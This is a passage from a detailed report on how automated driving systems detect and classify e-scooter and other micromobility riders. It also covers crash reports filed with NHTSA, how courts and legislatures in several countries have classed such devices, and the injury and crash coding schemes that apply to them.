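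The scores drop sharply for small objects, which Rasch and Pai define as covering less than 96 by 96 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. They note that distant road users pose less immediate risk, but a "small" rider may not be very distant. If the camera's lens takes in about 90 degrees, a rider seen from behind counts as small at roughly 11 metres, which a car at 18 miles per hour covers in under 1.5 seconds. Tight boxes are harder to draw around small objects, so a low score at that size doesn't mean that the detector misses half the riders. YOLO11 scored higher than RF-DETR on small riders (0.574 against 0.499), and with 57 million parameters to RF-DETR's 135 million, it is also more practical for a system that must run in real time.

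A detector in a car would probably not match these numbers, because none of the pictures came from a car and most show good weather. Rasch and Pai used a YOLO11 model to help choose frames from the video, which may have favoured scenes that a detector handles well. The detectors had trouble with fallen and folded scooters because the dataset has few of them.

### What a wrong label costs

In three seconds, a pedestrian walking at about 1.4 metres per second covers about 4 metres, while a scooter at 25 kilometres per hour covers about 21. If a system predicts the rider's path from the label "pedestrian" alone, its forecast will be about 17 metres short, or between three and four car lengths.

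Not every rider goes that fast. Prabu, Zhang and colleagues measured scooter speeds in Indianapolis for *Risk Assessment and Mitigation of E-Scooter Crashes with Naturalistic Driving Data* (2022). Volunteers drove a car with cameras and a lidar for 35 hours, mainly downtown, and the team took each scooter's median speed during an encounter. Most of the team worked at the same university as Apurv and colleagues, and both papers included a researcher from Toyota's safety centre.

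| Road user | Speed (m/s) | Distance in 3 seconds (m) | Shortfall if predicted at walking pace (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Average scooter in the Indianapolis encounters | 3.8 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| Scooter at 25 km/h | 6.9 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| Fastest scooter seen from the car | 9.0 | 27.0 | 22.8 |

For the average rider, the error is about one and a half car lengths. It would matter most where paths cross. Prabu and colleagues extended each car's and each scooter's path in a straight line at its current speed. If a car's path met a scooter's, the researchers calculated the gap time, which is the difference between their arrival times at the meeting point, and counted any gap under three seconds as a potential conflict.

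Suppose a car is 30 metres from a crossing and doing 10 metres per second, while a rider on the pavement is 15 metres from the same spot and doing 25 kilometres per hour. The rider arrives after 2.2 seconds and the car after 3, a gap of 0.8 seconds. Software that assumes walking pace would predict that the rider arrives after 10.7 seconds, long after the car has gone, so it would not slow the car for the rider.

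Gaps that short occurred among the 203 encounters that the team analysed from the car, of which 26% were potential conflicts, with an average minimum gap of 0.77 seconds. Time to collision (how long the car and the scooter would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction) averaged 3.8 seconds at the worst moment of a potential conflict, with a lowest value of just under one second. The car was going about twice as fast in the potential conflicts as in the other encounters (18 against 10 miles per hour), while the scooters' speeds barely differed.

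The team also recorded 7.5 hours from scooters carrying their own cameras and lidar. Of the 182 encounters they analysed from these recordings, 45% were potential conflicts. The share was probably higher than in the car recordings because of where people rode. The researchers asked their own riders to use the street, as Indianapolis's rules require, and cars came within 7 metres of them on average. Most of the scooters that the volunteers met while driving were on the pavement, and the average closest distance was 15 metres.

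The study has limits. Its abstract mentions 500 interactions, but the analysis covers 385. Humans drove all the cars. The team used the 2021 detection method to find scooter riders in the car's video, so the sample may underrepresent distant and hidden riders, whom that method tended to miss.

### When measured speed makes up for the label

When a driving system labels a rider wrongly, it doesn't have to guess the rider's speed from the category, because it can measure the speed directly. The Delft Prius does so even for objects that its detector couldn't name. If the car measures a rider at 7 metres per second, it can predict that speed whatever the label.

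The reply depends on how long the car has been watching. The simplest way to get a speed is to take two positions and divide the distance between them by the time, T. If each position is off by a typical error σ, the speed is off by about

√2 × σ / T

With a position error of 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two scans a tenth of a second apart is uncertain by 1.4 metres per second. If the scans are half a second apart, the uncertainty drops to 0.28 metres per second.

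A tracking filter also starts with an expectation, and the label can enter there. It combines the expected speed v_e and the measured speed v_m, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain:

estimate = v_e + K × (v_m − v_e), where K = s_e² / (s_e² + s_m²)

Here s_e and s_m are the uncertainties of the expectation and the measurement, and K is the weight given to the measurement. Suppose an engineer has tuned the pedestrian filter to expect 1.4 metres per second, give or take 0.5, and it is tracking a mislabelled scooter rider moving at 6.9. After a tenth of a second, K is 0.11 and the estimate is 2.0, still close to walking speed. After half a second, K is 0.76 and the estimate is 5.6. Real filters update with every scan, and their settings differ, but the effect of the wrong label fades in the same way. An engineer can weaken it from the start by allowing for a wider range of speeds,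 but this makes the estimates jumpier for people who really are walking.

So once the sensors have followed a rider for a second or two, the system should be able to make a reasonable forecast, whatever label it has given the rider. This is probably the usual situation. About three quarters of the encounters in Indianapolis were parallel, with the scooter travelling in the same direction as the car or towards it, and a rider alongside or ahead tends to stay in view for a while.

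Recognising a rider by comparing frames fails when the rider comes out from behind a parked van, because the tracker has no earlier frames of them. In their conclusion, Gilroy and colleagues call for detectors that can recognise a rider from a single frame when the rider emerges from behind an obstacle, and think that comparing frames is good enough for riders further off. Radar can measure speed in one scan, but only the part directed towards or away from the sensor, so it helps least with someone crossing at a right angle.

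A standing start is another problem, because a rider and a pedestrian waiting at the kerb both have a measured speed of zero but could move off very differently. If the scooter pulls away at 1.5 metres per second squared, it will cover almost 7 metres in three seconds and still be speeding up, while the pedestrian will cover about 4. The difference is most of a lane's width. Before they move, the car could predict this difference only from the label or some other cue, such as a foot on the deck. Past speed is also a poor guide to a sudden turn, such as a swerve off a crossing.

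The tracker also has to keep the history it collects, which Uber's software failed to do in Tempe.

If engineers designed cars to allow for every person near the road moving like a scooter, the cars would brake for people who were never going to get in their way, and braking can hurt people too. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, analysed hard braking by Amazon's Zoox robotaxis and found that it had contributed to four collisions involving vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Path prediction can fail even for vehicles as familiar as motorcycles. In one Zoox crash, in San Francisco in April 2024, a motorcyclist weaving between lanes came up behind a test vehicle and crossed from its left to its right. According to documents that NHTSA published, the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the vehicle.

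### Driverless cars and scooter riders, 2024 to 2026

Companies must report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA, which publishes their accounts with some details blacked out. The companies write the descriptions themselves, and most use "scooterist" or "scooter", which could also refer to a seated scooter or its rider.

In two of Waymo's San Francisco crashes, the car was moving at some speed and the rider came out from behind a building or another vehicle. In December 2024, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-9459* (2024), a Waymo car was approaching a green light when a rider entered the intersection against a red light. The rider had been on the pavement of the cross street, behind a building. The car braked, and the rider hit its passenger side and reported a minor injury. Waymo gave the car's speed as 12 miles per hour. In June 2025, according to NHTSA's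 *Report 30270-10977* (2025), a Waymo car was passing an SUV in the oncoming lane when a rider emerged from behind the SUV, apparently clipped its corner, crossed the centre line and hit the rear of the Waymo car on the driver's side. The rider stayed upright and left. Waymo gave its car's speed as 18 miles per hour.

A tracker has the least information in these conditions, but the software may not have made a mistake. Neither account includes the label the car gave the rider or the path it predicted for them, and a rider who appears a few metres away may leave no time to stop even if the software works correctly. Human drivers have trouble with this too. Waymo's *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* describes the reconstruction of 335 crashes in which human drivers hit pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, using video from the dashcam company Nexar. Poor visibility and surprising behaviour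 by the person who was hit were both associated with differences in collision speed and injury risk.

In other cases the car was standing still or nearly so:

- A rider behind a car that had stopped short of a full intersection tried to pass it on the left in December 2024 (NHTSA's *Report 30270-9312* (2024) gives Waymo's account).
- In June 2025 a car had stopped in its lane, hazard lights on, to pick up a passenger. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11014* (2025) lists no injuries.
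- A passenger opened the rear door of a car waiting in a queue at a red light, and a rider passing on the right ran into it, as Waymo told NHTSA.
- A rider reportedly suffered a minor injury in a crash with a car stopped at an intersection, which Waymo reported to NHTSA (2025) that August.
- In December 2025 a car turning right had stopped for pedestrians on the crossing when a rider in the bike lane came up from behind and made contact, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13564*.
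- A car slowing for a red light at 2 miles per hour collided with a motorized scooter travelling in the same lane in June 2026. NHTSA's *Report 30270-15401* (2026) lists only property damage.

Better detection of scooters would not obviously have prevented most of these incidents. A warning to the passenger before the door opened might have helped in one, and a different stopping place in another. Eight reports can't show how often Waymo's cars collide with scooters, or whether human drivers would do better on the same streets.

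Only one of the scooter crashes led a company to recall its software, and the stated defect was unrelated to the label. On 8 May 2025 a person on an e-scooter ran into an empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi had braked to yield at an intersection, according to NBC Miami's *Amazon's Zoox robotaxi unit issues second software recall in a month*. Zoox says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that the rider fell to the ground right beside the stopped vehicle, which then started to move. It didn't touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the first impact.

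Zoox traced the problem to its software, which could lose track of a person lying in certain spots directly next to a vehicle that was about to set off or moving at under half a metre per second. The company stopped its driverless service and had installed an update on all 270 affected vehicles by 21 May. The software could presumably have lost track of a fallen pedestrian too, but falls are common on scooters, so even a system that recognises upright riders perfectly needs to keep track of them on the ground.

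MotorBiscuit, a car-news site, describes a video from Austin, Texas, of a Waymo car on Guadalupe Street with an e-scooter rider a couple of car lengths ahead in the bike lane. The scooter bounced on the uneven surface, and the rider stumbled off it into the road in front of the car, which swerved and missed them. The site judged the reaction faster than many human drivers could have managed, but gave no measurement. Unlike the riders in the two San Francisco crashes at speed, this rider had been in plain view before the fall, so the car had the chance to track them. The video doesn't show whether the car's software classified the rider as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else.

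## How courts and legislatures classed the e-scooter

A driving system that has spotted an e-scooter rider still needs to know which traffic rules apply. How the law classes the scooter partly determines whether the system must give way or leave a set gap when overtaking, and where on the street it should expect riders. Judges can class a new machine by deciding that a word in an old statute covers it, as English judges have done since the 1870s. Legislatures can create a new category, as several did in 2019.

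### The bicycle as a carriage

In March 1879 a cyclist who had ridden downhill at a "furious pace" in Highgate, London, appealed against his conviction. Magistrates had convicted him under section 78 of the Highway Act 1835, which punished the furious driving of carriages. His lawyer argued in *Taylor v Goodwin* that nobody knew of bicycles when Parliament passed the Act, that nobody "drives" a bicycle, and that wheels alone don't make a thing a carriage, since a wheelbarrow isn't one. The lawyer added that if the word covered everything that carries a person, it would cover wheeled skates.

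Mr Justice Mellor rejected the appeal. He thought the word "carriage" covered a machine that carries its rider, and he compared the cyclist, who guides and propels the bicycle, to an engine driver. He also considered the mischief of the Act, meaning the harm Parliament had wanted to prevent. In his view, that harm was dangerous driving of any sort of carriage, which included speeding on a bicycle. The Spectator called the decision fortunate that week, because Parliament would otherwise have had to pass another Act for bicycles and tricycles.

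Judges did not always class a bicycle as a carriage. In *Williams v Ellis* (1880), the court held that a bicycle was not a carriage for a road toll, because the local Act covered only carriages moved by an animal or an engine. In *Cannan v Earl of Abingdon* (1900), a bicycle did count as a carriage at a toll bridge over the Thames, where the Act was worded differently. Each court was interpreting a particular statute, so a bicycle could be a carriage under one Act and not under another.

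In 1888 Parliament declared that, for the Highway Acts, bicycles, tricycles, velocipedes and "other similar machines" were carriages. Judges were still using that final catch-all in 2011. In *Corkery v Carpenter* (1950), a case about a drunk cyclist, Lord Goddard reasoned that a bicycle is a carriage "because it carries", a test that wheeled skates would also pass.

### "Intended for use on roads"

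A bicycle is legally a carriage, so a cyclist can commit a few offences with it, but the cyclist needs no licence or insurance. Those requirements apply to a "motor vehicle", which the Road Traffic Act 1988 defines as a "mechanically propelled vehicle intended or adapted for use on roads". An e-scooter clearly has a motor, but it is harder to say whether it is "intended" for use on roads, because the Act doesn't specify whose intention counts.

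In the High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v King* (2008), Mr Justice Walker traced his test back to Lord Parker's 1963 decision in *Burns v Currell*, a case about a go-kart. Lord Parker asked whether a reasonable person, on seeing the vehicle, would expect people to use it on roads, whatever the maker, seller or rider intended. The expected use had to be general, so an emergency, a single outing or the act of "some man losing his senses" did not count. The go-kart prosecution failed because the prosecutors could show only that one man had driven a go-kart on a road once.

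The Go-Ped, which reached the High Court in DPP v Saddington in 2000, was much closer to an e-scooter. The rider stood on a small platform above a 22.5 cc engine. The Go-Ped could reach 20 miles per hour but had weak brakes, poor steering and no lights. Michael Saddington had ridden one through a red light while disqualified from driving, and the magistrates dismissed the charges because they didn't think it was a motor vehicle. On appeal his lawyer stressed how unfit the machine was for the road, an argument Lord Justice Pill found ironic coming from the defendant.

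Pill concluded that the Go-Ped was a motor vehicle. The test, he wrote, was whether a reasonable person would expect people to ride it on roads, even if that person probably wouldn't do so for safety reasons. He expected people to ride it there because many of these scooters were in circulation, they offered a quick way through traffic, and buyers would largely ignore the distributors' advice to keep off the road. He didn't think the Go-Ped's need for a hard, flat surface proved that it was meant for roads, because people could use it on private land.

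Under Pill's reasoning, a machine's legal class depends on a forecast of how people will use it, which is hard to make when the machine is new, as the King case shows. Paul King had paid £60 for a City Mantis, a folding electric scooter with a seat, a top speed of 10 miles per hour and a motor that was either fully on or off. The district judge acquitted him, partly because he knew of nobody else riding one on the road. The High Court replied that a judge's experience depends on where the judge lives and what the local shops stock. The prosecution's lawyer explained that this was one of the first such scooters sold in that part of Somerset.

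With no evidence either way, Walker reasoned from the design. The City Mantis could run only on smooth surfaces, and teenagers could easily use it. He thought a reasonable person, asked where a teenager would find the space to ride it, would have to answer that it "might well be used on the road". The district judge had also treated "toy" and "motor vehicle" as alternatives, but Walker held that a scooter could be both. The High Court ruled that the district judge had misdirected himself in law, and it sent the case back with an order to convict King. The government's guidance on mini scooters also cites Winter v DPP, a 2002 High Court decision about another electric scooter, as confirming its view of these machines.

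The Segway came next. Police stopped Phillip Coates in February 2010 as he rode one along a pavement in Barnsley. They charged him under section 72 of the 1835 Act, which makes it an offence to ride on a footpath or to drive a carriage on one. According to Police Professional's *Is it an offence to ride a Segway on the pavement?* (2011), the judges found against him on every point:

- **Riding.** People ride bicycles on pavements, and the only material difference is that a Segway rider stands.
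- **Driving a carriage.** Coates guided and propelled the machine, as a cyclist does. A Segway was a carriage by the same reasoning as a bicycle, and it was also a "similar machine" under the 1888 wording.
- **Motor vehicle.** A reasonable person would expect to see it on roads. The manufacturer's statement that it wasn't intended for them did not settle the matter.

The judges also refused to be guided by other European countries that allowed Segways on pavements or, as the legal blogger ObiterJ noted in *What is a Segway?* (2011), by ministers' opinions. ObiterJ described the 1835 Act as "always speaking", the lawyers' term for a statute that judges apply to things invented after it. Lord Justice Munby added in *Coates v Crown Prosecution Service* that a machine can be a carriage without being a motor vehicle. The pavement offence therefore doesn't depend on the motor. Coates had to pay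 a £75 fine and £265 in costs and surcharge.

### Britain in late 2026

The reasoning from the Go-Ped and Segway cases applies to e-scooters without any new decision. According to the government's guidance *Powered transporters*, these machines have no legal regime of their own, so the law on motor vehicles covers them and riders need a licence and insurance. The Metropolitan Police say that owners can't currently buy insurance for a private e-scooter, which makes it illegal to ride one on a road, pavement or in a park. The ban follows from the 1988 definition and the lack of insurance, since Parliament never passed a specific ban on e-scooters.

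Because the court stretched an old word, the law covered the Go-Ped from its first day on the road, and a disqualified driver couldn't escape his ban by switching to a machine that Parliament hadn't thought of. But the court could answer only yes or no. Its yes gave a stand-up scooter the same legal class as a lorry, though a no would have let people ride Go-Peds without a licence or insurance. No judge could have allowed scooters on cycle lanes at 12 miles per hour, for example, because that would have needed new rules.

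Since 2020 ministers have made an exception for rental scooters in trial areas, changing the regulations to let people ride them on public roads. According to the government's page on the *Rental e-scooter trials*, the scooters are still motor vehicles, and the licence and insurance rules still apply. Riders in London's scheme covered 2.8 million kilometres in its first year and 3.6 million in its second. *London's e-scooter trial progresses as UK legislation remains pending* (Musa, 2026) reports that a third phase, operated by Voi and Lime, began there this year and will last until the national trials expire in May 2028.

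The UK government still hasn't created a legal category for the e-scooter. The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026 allows it to license shared micromobility, meaning hire schemes for small vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Shared cycle scheme licensing* (2026), the first consultation on using that power, opened on 5 November and covers only pedal cycles and electric cycles. The department is drawing lessons for bicycles from the e-scooter trials.

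### Categories written for the scooter

A European Union regulation in force since 2016 sets construction rules for mopeds, motorcycles and other light vehicles with two, three or four wheels, but it excludes any vehicle without a seat. An e-scooter maker therefore certifies its own product against general safety rules, and each country decides whether people may ride it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group that campaigns for fewer road deaths, surveyed the rules in 32 countries in *Improving the Road Safety of E-Scooters* (2024). It found that 20 countries capped e-scooter speeds at 25 kilometres per hour and 11 at 20.

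**Germany's** 2019 ordinance on small electric vehicles treats the e-scooter as a new category of motor vehicle, with a design speed of 6 to 20 kilometres per hour, a motor of at most 500 watts and a weight of at most 55 kilograms. Each vehicle must pass braking and handling tests to get an operating permit, and its owner must add an insurance sticker. Riders must use cycle paths and cycle lanes where they exist and the carriageway elsewhere, and may not use the pavement. In late 2024 the government was revising the ordinance and planned to require turn signals.

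German lawmakers and English judges both classed the e-scooter as a motor vehicle. But the German ordinance sets rules that owners can meet, such as buying an insurance sticker, while British riders can't find an insurer.

**France** added "motorised personal transport devices" to its highway code by a decree of October 2019. These are vehicles for one person that have no seat or space for goods, use a non-combustion motor, and have a top speed above 6 and up to 25 kilometres per hour. In towns, riders must use cycle lanes or paths where they exist and otherwise roads with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour or less. Local authorities can allow the devices on pavements, where the limit is 6 kilometres per hour. Riders must wear a reflective vest on the rural roads where the devices are allowed, and anywhere in poor visibility.

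The Wisconsin legislature's *2019 Wisconsin Act 11*, from July 2019, defined an "electric scooter" as a device weighing under 100 pounds, with handlebars and an electric motor, that can go no faster than 20 miles per hour on level pavement under motor power alone. The definition excludes mopeds, electric bicycles and Segway-type devices, and does not require the rider to stand.

Under the Act, a person riding a scooter is not a pedestrian, and the scooter is not a "vehicle" except where a statute specifically makes it one. The legislature listed the traffic rules for which it does count as a vehicle, including those on signals, turning and speed. It also counts as a vehicle in the state's littering law, but not for registration. The Act amended more than 80 existing provisions and added four, and many of the changes simply insert "electric scooter" into a list next to "bicycle". This took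 more work than the single judgment in which an English judge classed the Segway, but it let Wisconsin's legislators choose each legal consequence, while the judge had to accept all those attached to an existing word.

Other countries passed laws that put the e-scooter in an existing category. Sweden and Norway classed it as a bicycle, according to *Light electric vehicles (LEVs)*, a fact sheet from SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research. Greece divides scooters by speed and counts riders as pedestrians if their scooters can't go faster than 6 kilometres per hour.

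### One model at a time in the Netherlands

Dutch law has a category that an e-scooter could fit, but membership depends on a decision by a minister. A "special moped" is a light motor vehicle outside the European rules, perhaps because it has no saddle, with a top speed of 25 kilometres per hour and an electric motor of no more than 4 kilowatts. Since 2011 the minister responsible for roads has been able to admit such vehicles to public roads. SWOV describes the procedure, as the government revised it in June 2021:

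1. The manufacturer, importer or distributor applies, and has to show that the vehicle is well built and safe to use, and that every later copy will be identical.
2. SWOV assesses the risks of the vehicle concept, a group of vehicles with similar design and use. It looks for dangers in the way the vehicle, its operator and surrounding traffic interact.
3. The Netherlands Vehicle Authority inspects the vehicle, tests it in operation and advises the minister.
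4. The minister decides.

In England the order is reversed, and a judge classes a machine after it has reached the road and somebody has got into trouble. SWOV's risk assessment also covers differences in speed, which a construction standard can miss. A scooter with good brakes and lights can still be dangerous if it travels much faster than the people around it.

The Dutch had reason to be cautious. In 2018 four children died when a train hit a Stint, an electric cart for taking children to and from day care, at a level crossing in the town of Oss. The Stint had been approved as a special moped, but approval had not prevented the deaths. The government tightened the rule in 2019, and the Dutch Safety Board recommended a review of how new vehicles get onto the road.

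The review led to a plan for a new admission framework with four categories. One was for electric bicycles, which would still need no approval, and two were for cargo vehicles and passenger carriers weighing more than 55 kilograms. The e-scooter and the Segway fell into the remaining category, 1b, for vehicles under 55 kilograms without pedal assistance. These would go through a procedure much like the existing one, followed by production checks.

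SWOV expected the framework to take effect in January 2023. In November 2024 ETSC still listed the Netherlands as allowing only special mopeds, and named it with Britain among the notable exceptions to the European trend of permitting private e-scooters. SWOV's list of admitted vehicles had fewer than 20 entries, several of them Segways or kickbikes. People in the Netherlands still owned 167,000 e-scooters, by SWOV's estimate from a 2021 market survey, but nobody knows how many of them are used on public roads.

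### California had the category already

Section 407.5 of California's Vehicle Code defines a "motorized scooter" as a two-wheeled device with handlebars, a motor, and a floorboard designed for standing on while riding. The legislature added it in 1999, about 18 years before Bird put its first shared scooters on the street in Santa Monica. Legislators wrote the definition in response to the scooters of that time, such as the Go-Ped, and it covers scooters with other power sources as well as electric ones. At about the same time, Lord Justice Pill decided that a Go-Ped was a motor vehicle.

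Bird's scooters fitted the definition. The law already limited riders to 15 miles per hour, required them to use a bicycle lane where there was one, and banned them from riding along the sidewalk. Santa Monica had not previously had a company leaving hundreds of rental scooters around the city, and its 2018 pilot regulated operators and fleet sizes. The state relaxed its helmet requirement for adults that year but kept the category.

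When Waymo told its annotators to label people on electric kick scooters as pedestrians, its home state of California had been classing the scooters separately for about 20 years. The law alone therefore can't explain why e-scooters were slow to appear in driving datasets. Waymo had a reason to depart from the legal category, because its software, unlike a legislature, has to recognise people from images.

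### The same scooter in six places

One example is a privately owned e-scooter that has a 350-watt motor, weighs 20 kilograms and can reach 25 kilometres per hour (15.5 miles per hour). It has lights and a bell, but no authority has approved the model.

| Place | Class in law | Speed limit in the rules | Where people may ride | This scooter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | motor vehicle | 15.5 mph, for trial rentals only | trial rentals: roads and cycle lanes in trial areas | illegal in public |
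| Germany | small electric vehicle, a type of motor vehicle | 20 km/h | cycle paths and lanes, otherwise the carriageway | too fast to qualify |
| France | motorised personal transport device | 25 km/h | cycle lanes, slower town roads, pavements where authorities allow it | legal |
| Netherlands | special moped, if admitted | 25 km/h | public roads, for admitted models | illegal until the minister admits the model |
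| Wisconsin | electric scooter | 20 mph (32 km/h) | roads, shoulders and bicycle lanes, subject to local limits | legal |
| California | motorized scooter | 15 mph (24 km/h) | bicycle lanes and slower roads, not sidewalks | legal for a licensed driver |

The scooter and the way it moves are the same in every row. The laws differ because courts and legislatures were answering different questions, such as who should pay for an injury or whether a machine should be on the road at all. Germany's limit of 20 kilometres per hour is a judgement about acceptable risk. A German court would have to treat a scooter capable of 25 as a different sort of object, although the limit isn't based on the idea that it is one.

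### What a car should expect of the rider

An engineer could use these rules to set a car's starting assumptions about riders before it has measured anything. The legal maximum speed is 5.6 metres per second in Germany and 8.9 in Wisconsin. Over three seconds, a rider at the limit covers 17 metres in Germany and 27 in Wisconsin, so a car moved from one to the other with its settings unchanged could misjudge a rider's position by 10 metres. In Germany the car should look for riders mainly on cycle paths and at the edge of the carriageway. In a French town it also has to allow for riders on pavements that the local authority has opened to them.

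Riders break these rules so often that a driving system can't assume they will be followed. In Indianapolis, most of the scooters Prabu and colleagues saw from the car were on the pavement, against the city's rules. SWOV also reports that people quite often ride on pavements where this is illegal. Speed caps are unreliable too. ETSC describes apps and online tutorials for removing them, and police in Valencia, Spain, use a portable roller device to catch modified scooters, with fines of €500.

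A ban gives a self-driving car even less information about the riders it will meet. Eleven riders of e-scooters and similar devices died in Great Britain in 2022, when the only legal e-scooters on public roads were trial rentals. The British rental limit of 15.5 miles per hour doesn't apply to private scooters, because riding them in public is banned. A car in London should be able to handle rental riders at up to that speed and private riders at whatever speed their scooters can reach. Cars in the Netherlands will also meet scooters that aren't legal on the road.

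Mislabelling a scooter rider as a pedestrian can lead an automated car to break the law only where the law treats the two differently. In Wisconsin, a driver overtaking a bicycle or an electric scooter must leave at least 3 feet (0.9 metres). If engineers attach that rule only to the label "cyclist", the car may not apply it to a scooter rider labelled as a pedestrian. The same mistake would matter less at a crossing with signals. Drivers there must give way to pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders who have started to cross on a green signal, provided that the cyclists and scooter riders ride in a way that is safe for people on foot.

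Since July 2024, the EU has required new car models to have automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, but the braking does not have to detect e-scooter riders. The European Transport Safety Council, citing 2021 reports by Thatcham, a British research centre for motor insurers, and the Austrian Road Safety Board, warned that detection systems in new cars failed to recognise these riders reliably, especially above 10 kilometres per hour. It asked the EU to add e-scooter riders to the requirement and to test for them. As of November 2024, the EU also had no common construction rules for e-scooters, and the European Commission had only ordered a study of whether the EU needed them.

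The EU's crash database classes e-scooters as "motorised micro-mobility devices", a category that covers any one-person electric device with at least one wheel and a top speed of up to 25 kilometres per hour, including Segways and monowheels. In the 22 countries with figures for both years, deaths among riders in this class rose from 81 in 2021 to 119 in 2022. ETSC assumes that the vast majority were on e-scooters, but the database doesn't distinguish them from riders of the rarer devices. Use also grew, and few countries record how far people ride, so it is unclear from these figures whether riding became more dangerous.

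## One-wheels and other devices with no class of their own

The class for small electric devices in EU crash data covers only those with a top speed of up to 25 kilometres per hour. The Onewheel XR, a self-balancing board on sale by 2019, can reach about 31, so strictly it doesn't qualify. Rare devices are often left unclassified or put in a catch-all class because too few people ride them for anyone to define a class for them.

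### A person standing sideways

Fang, Agrawal and Hooper (2019), in *How and Where Should I Ride This Thing?*, compiled manufacturers' figures for dozens of small devices on behalf of the Mineta Transportation Institute in San José, California. Four kinds have no handlebars, or usually none:

| Device | Wheels | How the rider stands | Weight (lb) | Top speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-wheel | one, in the middle of the board | sideways, a foot on either side of the wheel | 25–30 | 12–19 |
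| Electric unicycle | one, between the feet | facing forward | 22–35 | 10–15 |
| Hoverboard | two, side by side | facing forward | 22–32 | 7–10 |
| Electric skateboard | four | sideways | 8–17 | 10–26 |

A one-wheel rider leans forward to speed up, leans back to slow down, and shifts weight to one side to turn. The motor keeps the board level, but a board pushed past its limits can stop balancing and throw its rider. In 2023 the manufacturer recalled about 300,000 Onewheels because of this problem, after reports of four deaths.

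A one-wheel rider seen from ahead or behind looks much like a pedestrian. The Onewheel XR is 30 inches long, 9 inches wide and 11.5 inches high. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, taken through a lens that covers 90 degrees, an adult 30 metres away is about 56 pixels tall. The stem of an e-scooter would take up about 34 pixels of height in front of the rider. From ahead or behind, the one-wheel board is a patch about 7 pixels wide and 9 high under the rider's shoes. From the side, it is about 24 pixels long and easier to recognise.

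A one-wheel rider's stance can also mislead, because a rider coming straight towards a car stands side-on to it, as a person crossing the road does. A model that judges heading partly from posture could be wrong by 90 degrees and predict that the rider will walk slowly across the lane instead of travelling along it. At 19 miles per hour, the rider covers 25 metres in three seconds, about six times as far as a pedestrian. Perhaps few riders go that fast, but the speed studies that Fang and colleagues gathered did not cover one-wheels. The skateboarders in those studies averaged just under 10 miles per hour.

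Waymo has at least some way of telling skaters from walkers. According to Waymo's *Freedom to Roll*, a promotional piece about skating groups in Los Angeles, the passenger screen shows roller bladers and skaters with their own icons. The company's public dataset has no class for either. The icons don't show whether the car also predicts a skater's path differently from a walker's.

### The engineers' typology

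In 2019 the standards body SAE published J3194, a classification of powered micromobility vehicles. According to *The basics of micromobility and related motorized devices for personal transport* (Sandt, 2019), it covers vehicles that weigh less than 500 pounds and have a top speed of 30 miles per hour or less. SAE sorts these vehicles by whether they have a centre column, a seat, working pedals and a floorboard, and whether they balance themselves. This produces six types: powered bicycles, standing scooters, seated scooters, self-balancing boards, non-self-balancing boards and skates.

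One-wheels, hoverboards and Segways are self-balancing boards, while electric skateboards are non-self-balancing boards. This classification doesn't depend on the number of wheels, and it gives both one-wheels and electric skateboards a class.

The type still covers machines that move very differently. SAE adds bands for weight, width and speed, but a 27-pound one-wheel with a top speed of 19 miles per hour and a 32-pound hoverboard with a top speed of 10 fall into the same bands (up to 50 pounds, up to 3 feet wide, and above 8 and up to 20 miles per hour). If they passed a point together at top speed, they would be 12 metres apart three seconds later.

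Sandt, writing for the US Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center, used SAE's definitions but not its six types. Her table of common devices has one column for e-scooters, three for electric bicycles and one headed "Other", which covers electric skateboards, electric skates, hoverboards and "balance wheels". All four example brands in that column made electric skateboards, so a traffic official would learn little about one-wheels from the table.

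### Codes for the injured

US hospitals and ambulance crews record the cause of an injury with codes from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. It had no code for e-scooters until October 2020. NEMSIS's *Micromobility* (2023), a guide to searching the national database of ambulance records, explains that before then crews usually used the general codes for a "pedestrian conveyance" or a bicycle. The October 2020 revision added one set of codes for a pedestrian on a standing electric scooter and another for a pedestrian on an "other standing micro-mobility pedestrian conveyance". The one-wheel belongs in the second set, with hoverboards and Segways.

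The word "pedestrian" comes from the older codes, which treat a person on a small device as a pedestrian with a conveyance, a group that also includes people using roller skates, sleds, skis and prams. Electric bicycles got their own codes in October 2022, but within the motorcycle group. These records therefore classify people hurt while standing on a board as pedestrians and people hurt on electric bicycles as motorcyclists, even if both were travelling at 20 miles per hour.

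The new catch-all code did add information about whether a device has a motor. In the NEMSIS list, the motor entry is a question mark for the old "other pedestrian conveyance" code and "yes" for the new one. Electric skateboards are still awkward to classify, because a coder could reasonably pick either the new code or the ordinary skateboard code, which NEMSIS lists as unpowered.

NEMSIS also warns that searching only for the specific codes will miss many relevant records. If the count for "other standing micro-mobility" rose after 2020, some of the rise would come from crews learning that the code existed.

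### What the car hit

The crash reports that companies have had to send NHTSA since June 2021 include a field called "Crash With", in which the company chooses one of 16 options. Eight are for motor vehicles, with separate options for cars, SUVs, vans and pickup trucks. Three are for people outside motor vehicles: "Non-Motorist: Pedestrian", "Non-Motorist: Cyclist" and "Non-Motorist: Other". The remaining five are a pole or tree, another fixed object, an animal, "Other, see Narrative" and unknown.

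In the instructions for an early version, *Incident Report Form*, NHTSA defined a pedestrian as any human who is not on a motorized or non-motorized transport. A cyclist was a non-motorized vehicle with two or three wheels, and a motorcycle was a motorized one. "Non-Motorist: Other" had no definition. Applied literally, these rules give some odd results:

| Device | Motor | Wheels | Option under the literal definitions |
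|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | no | 2 | Cyclist |
| Kick scooter without a motor | no | 2 | Cyclist |
| E-scooter | yes | 2 | Motorcycle |
| Hoverboard | yes | 2 | Motorcycle |
| One-wheel | yes | 1 | Non-Motorist: Other |
| Electric skateboard | yes | 4 | Non-Motorist: Other |

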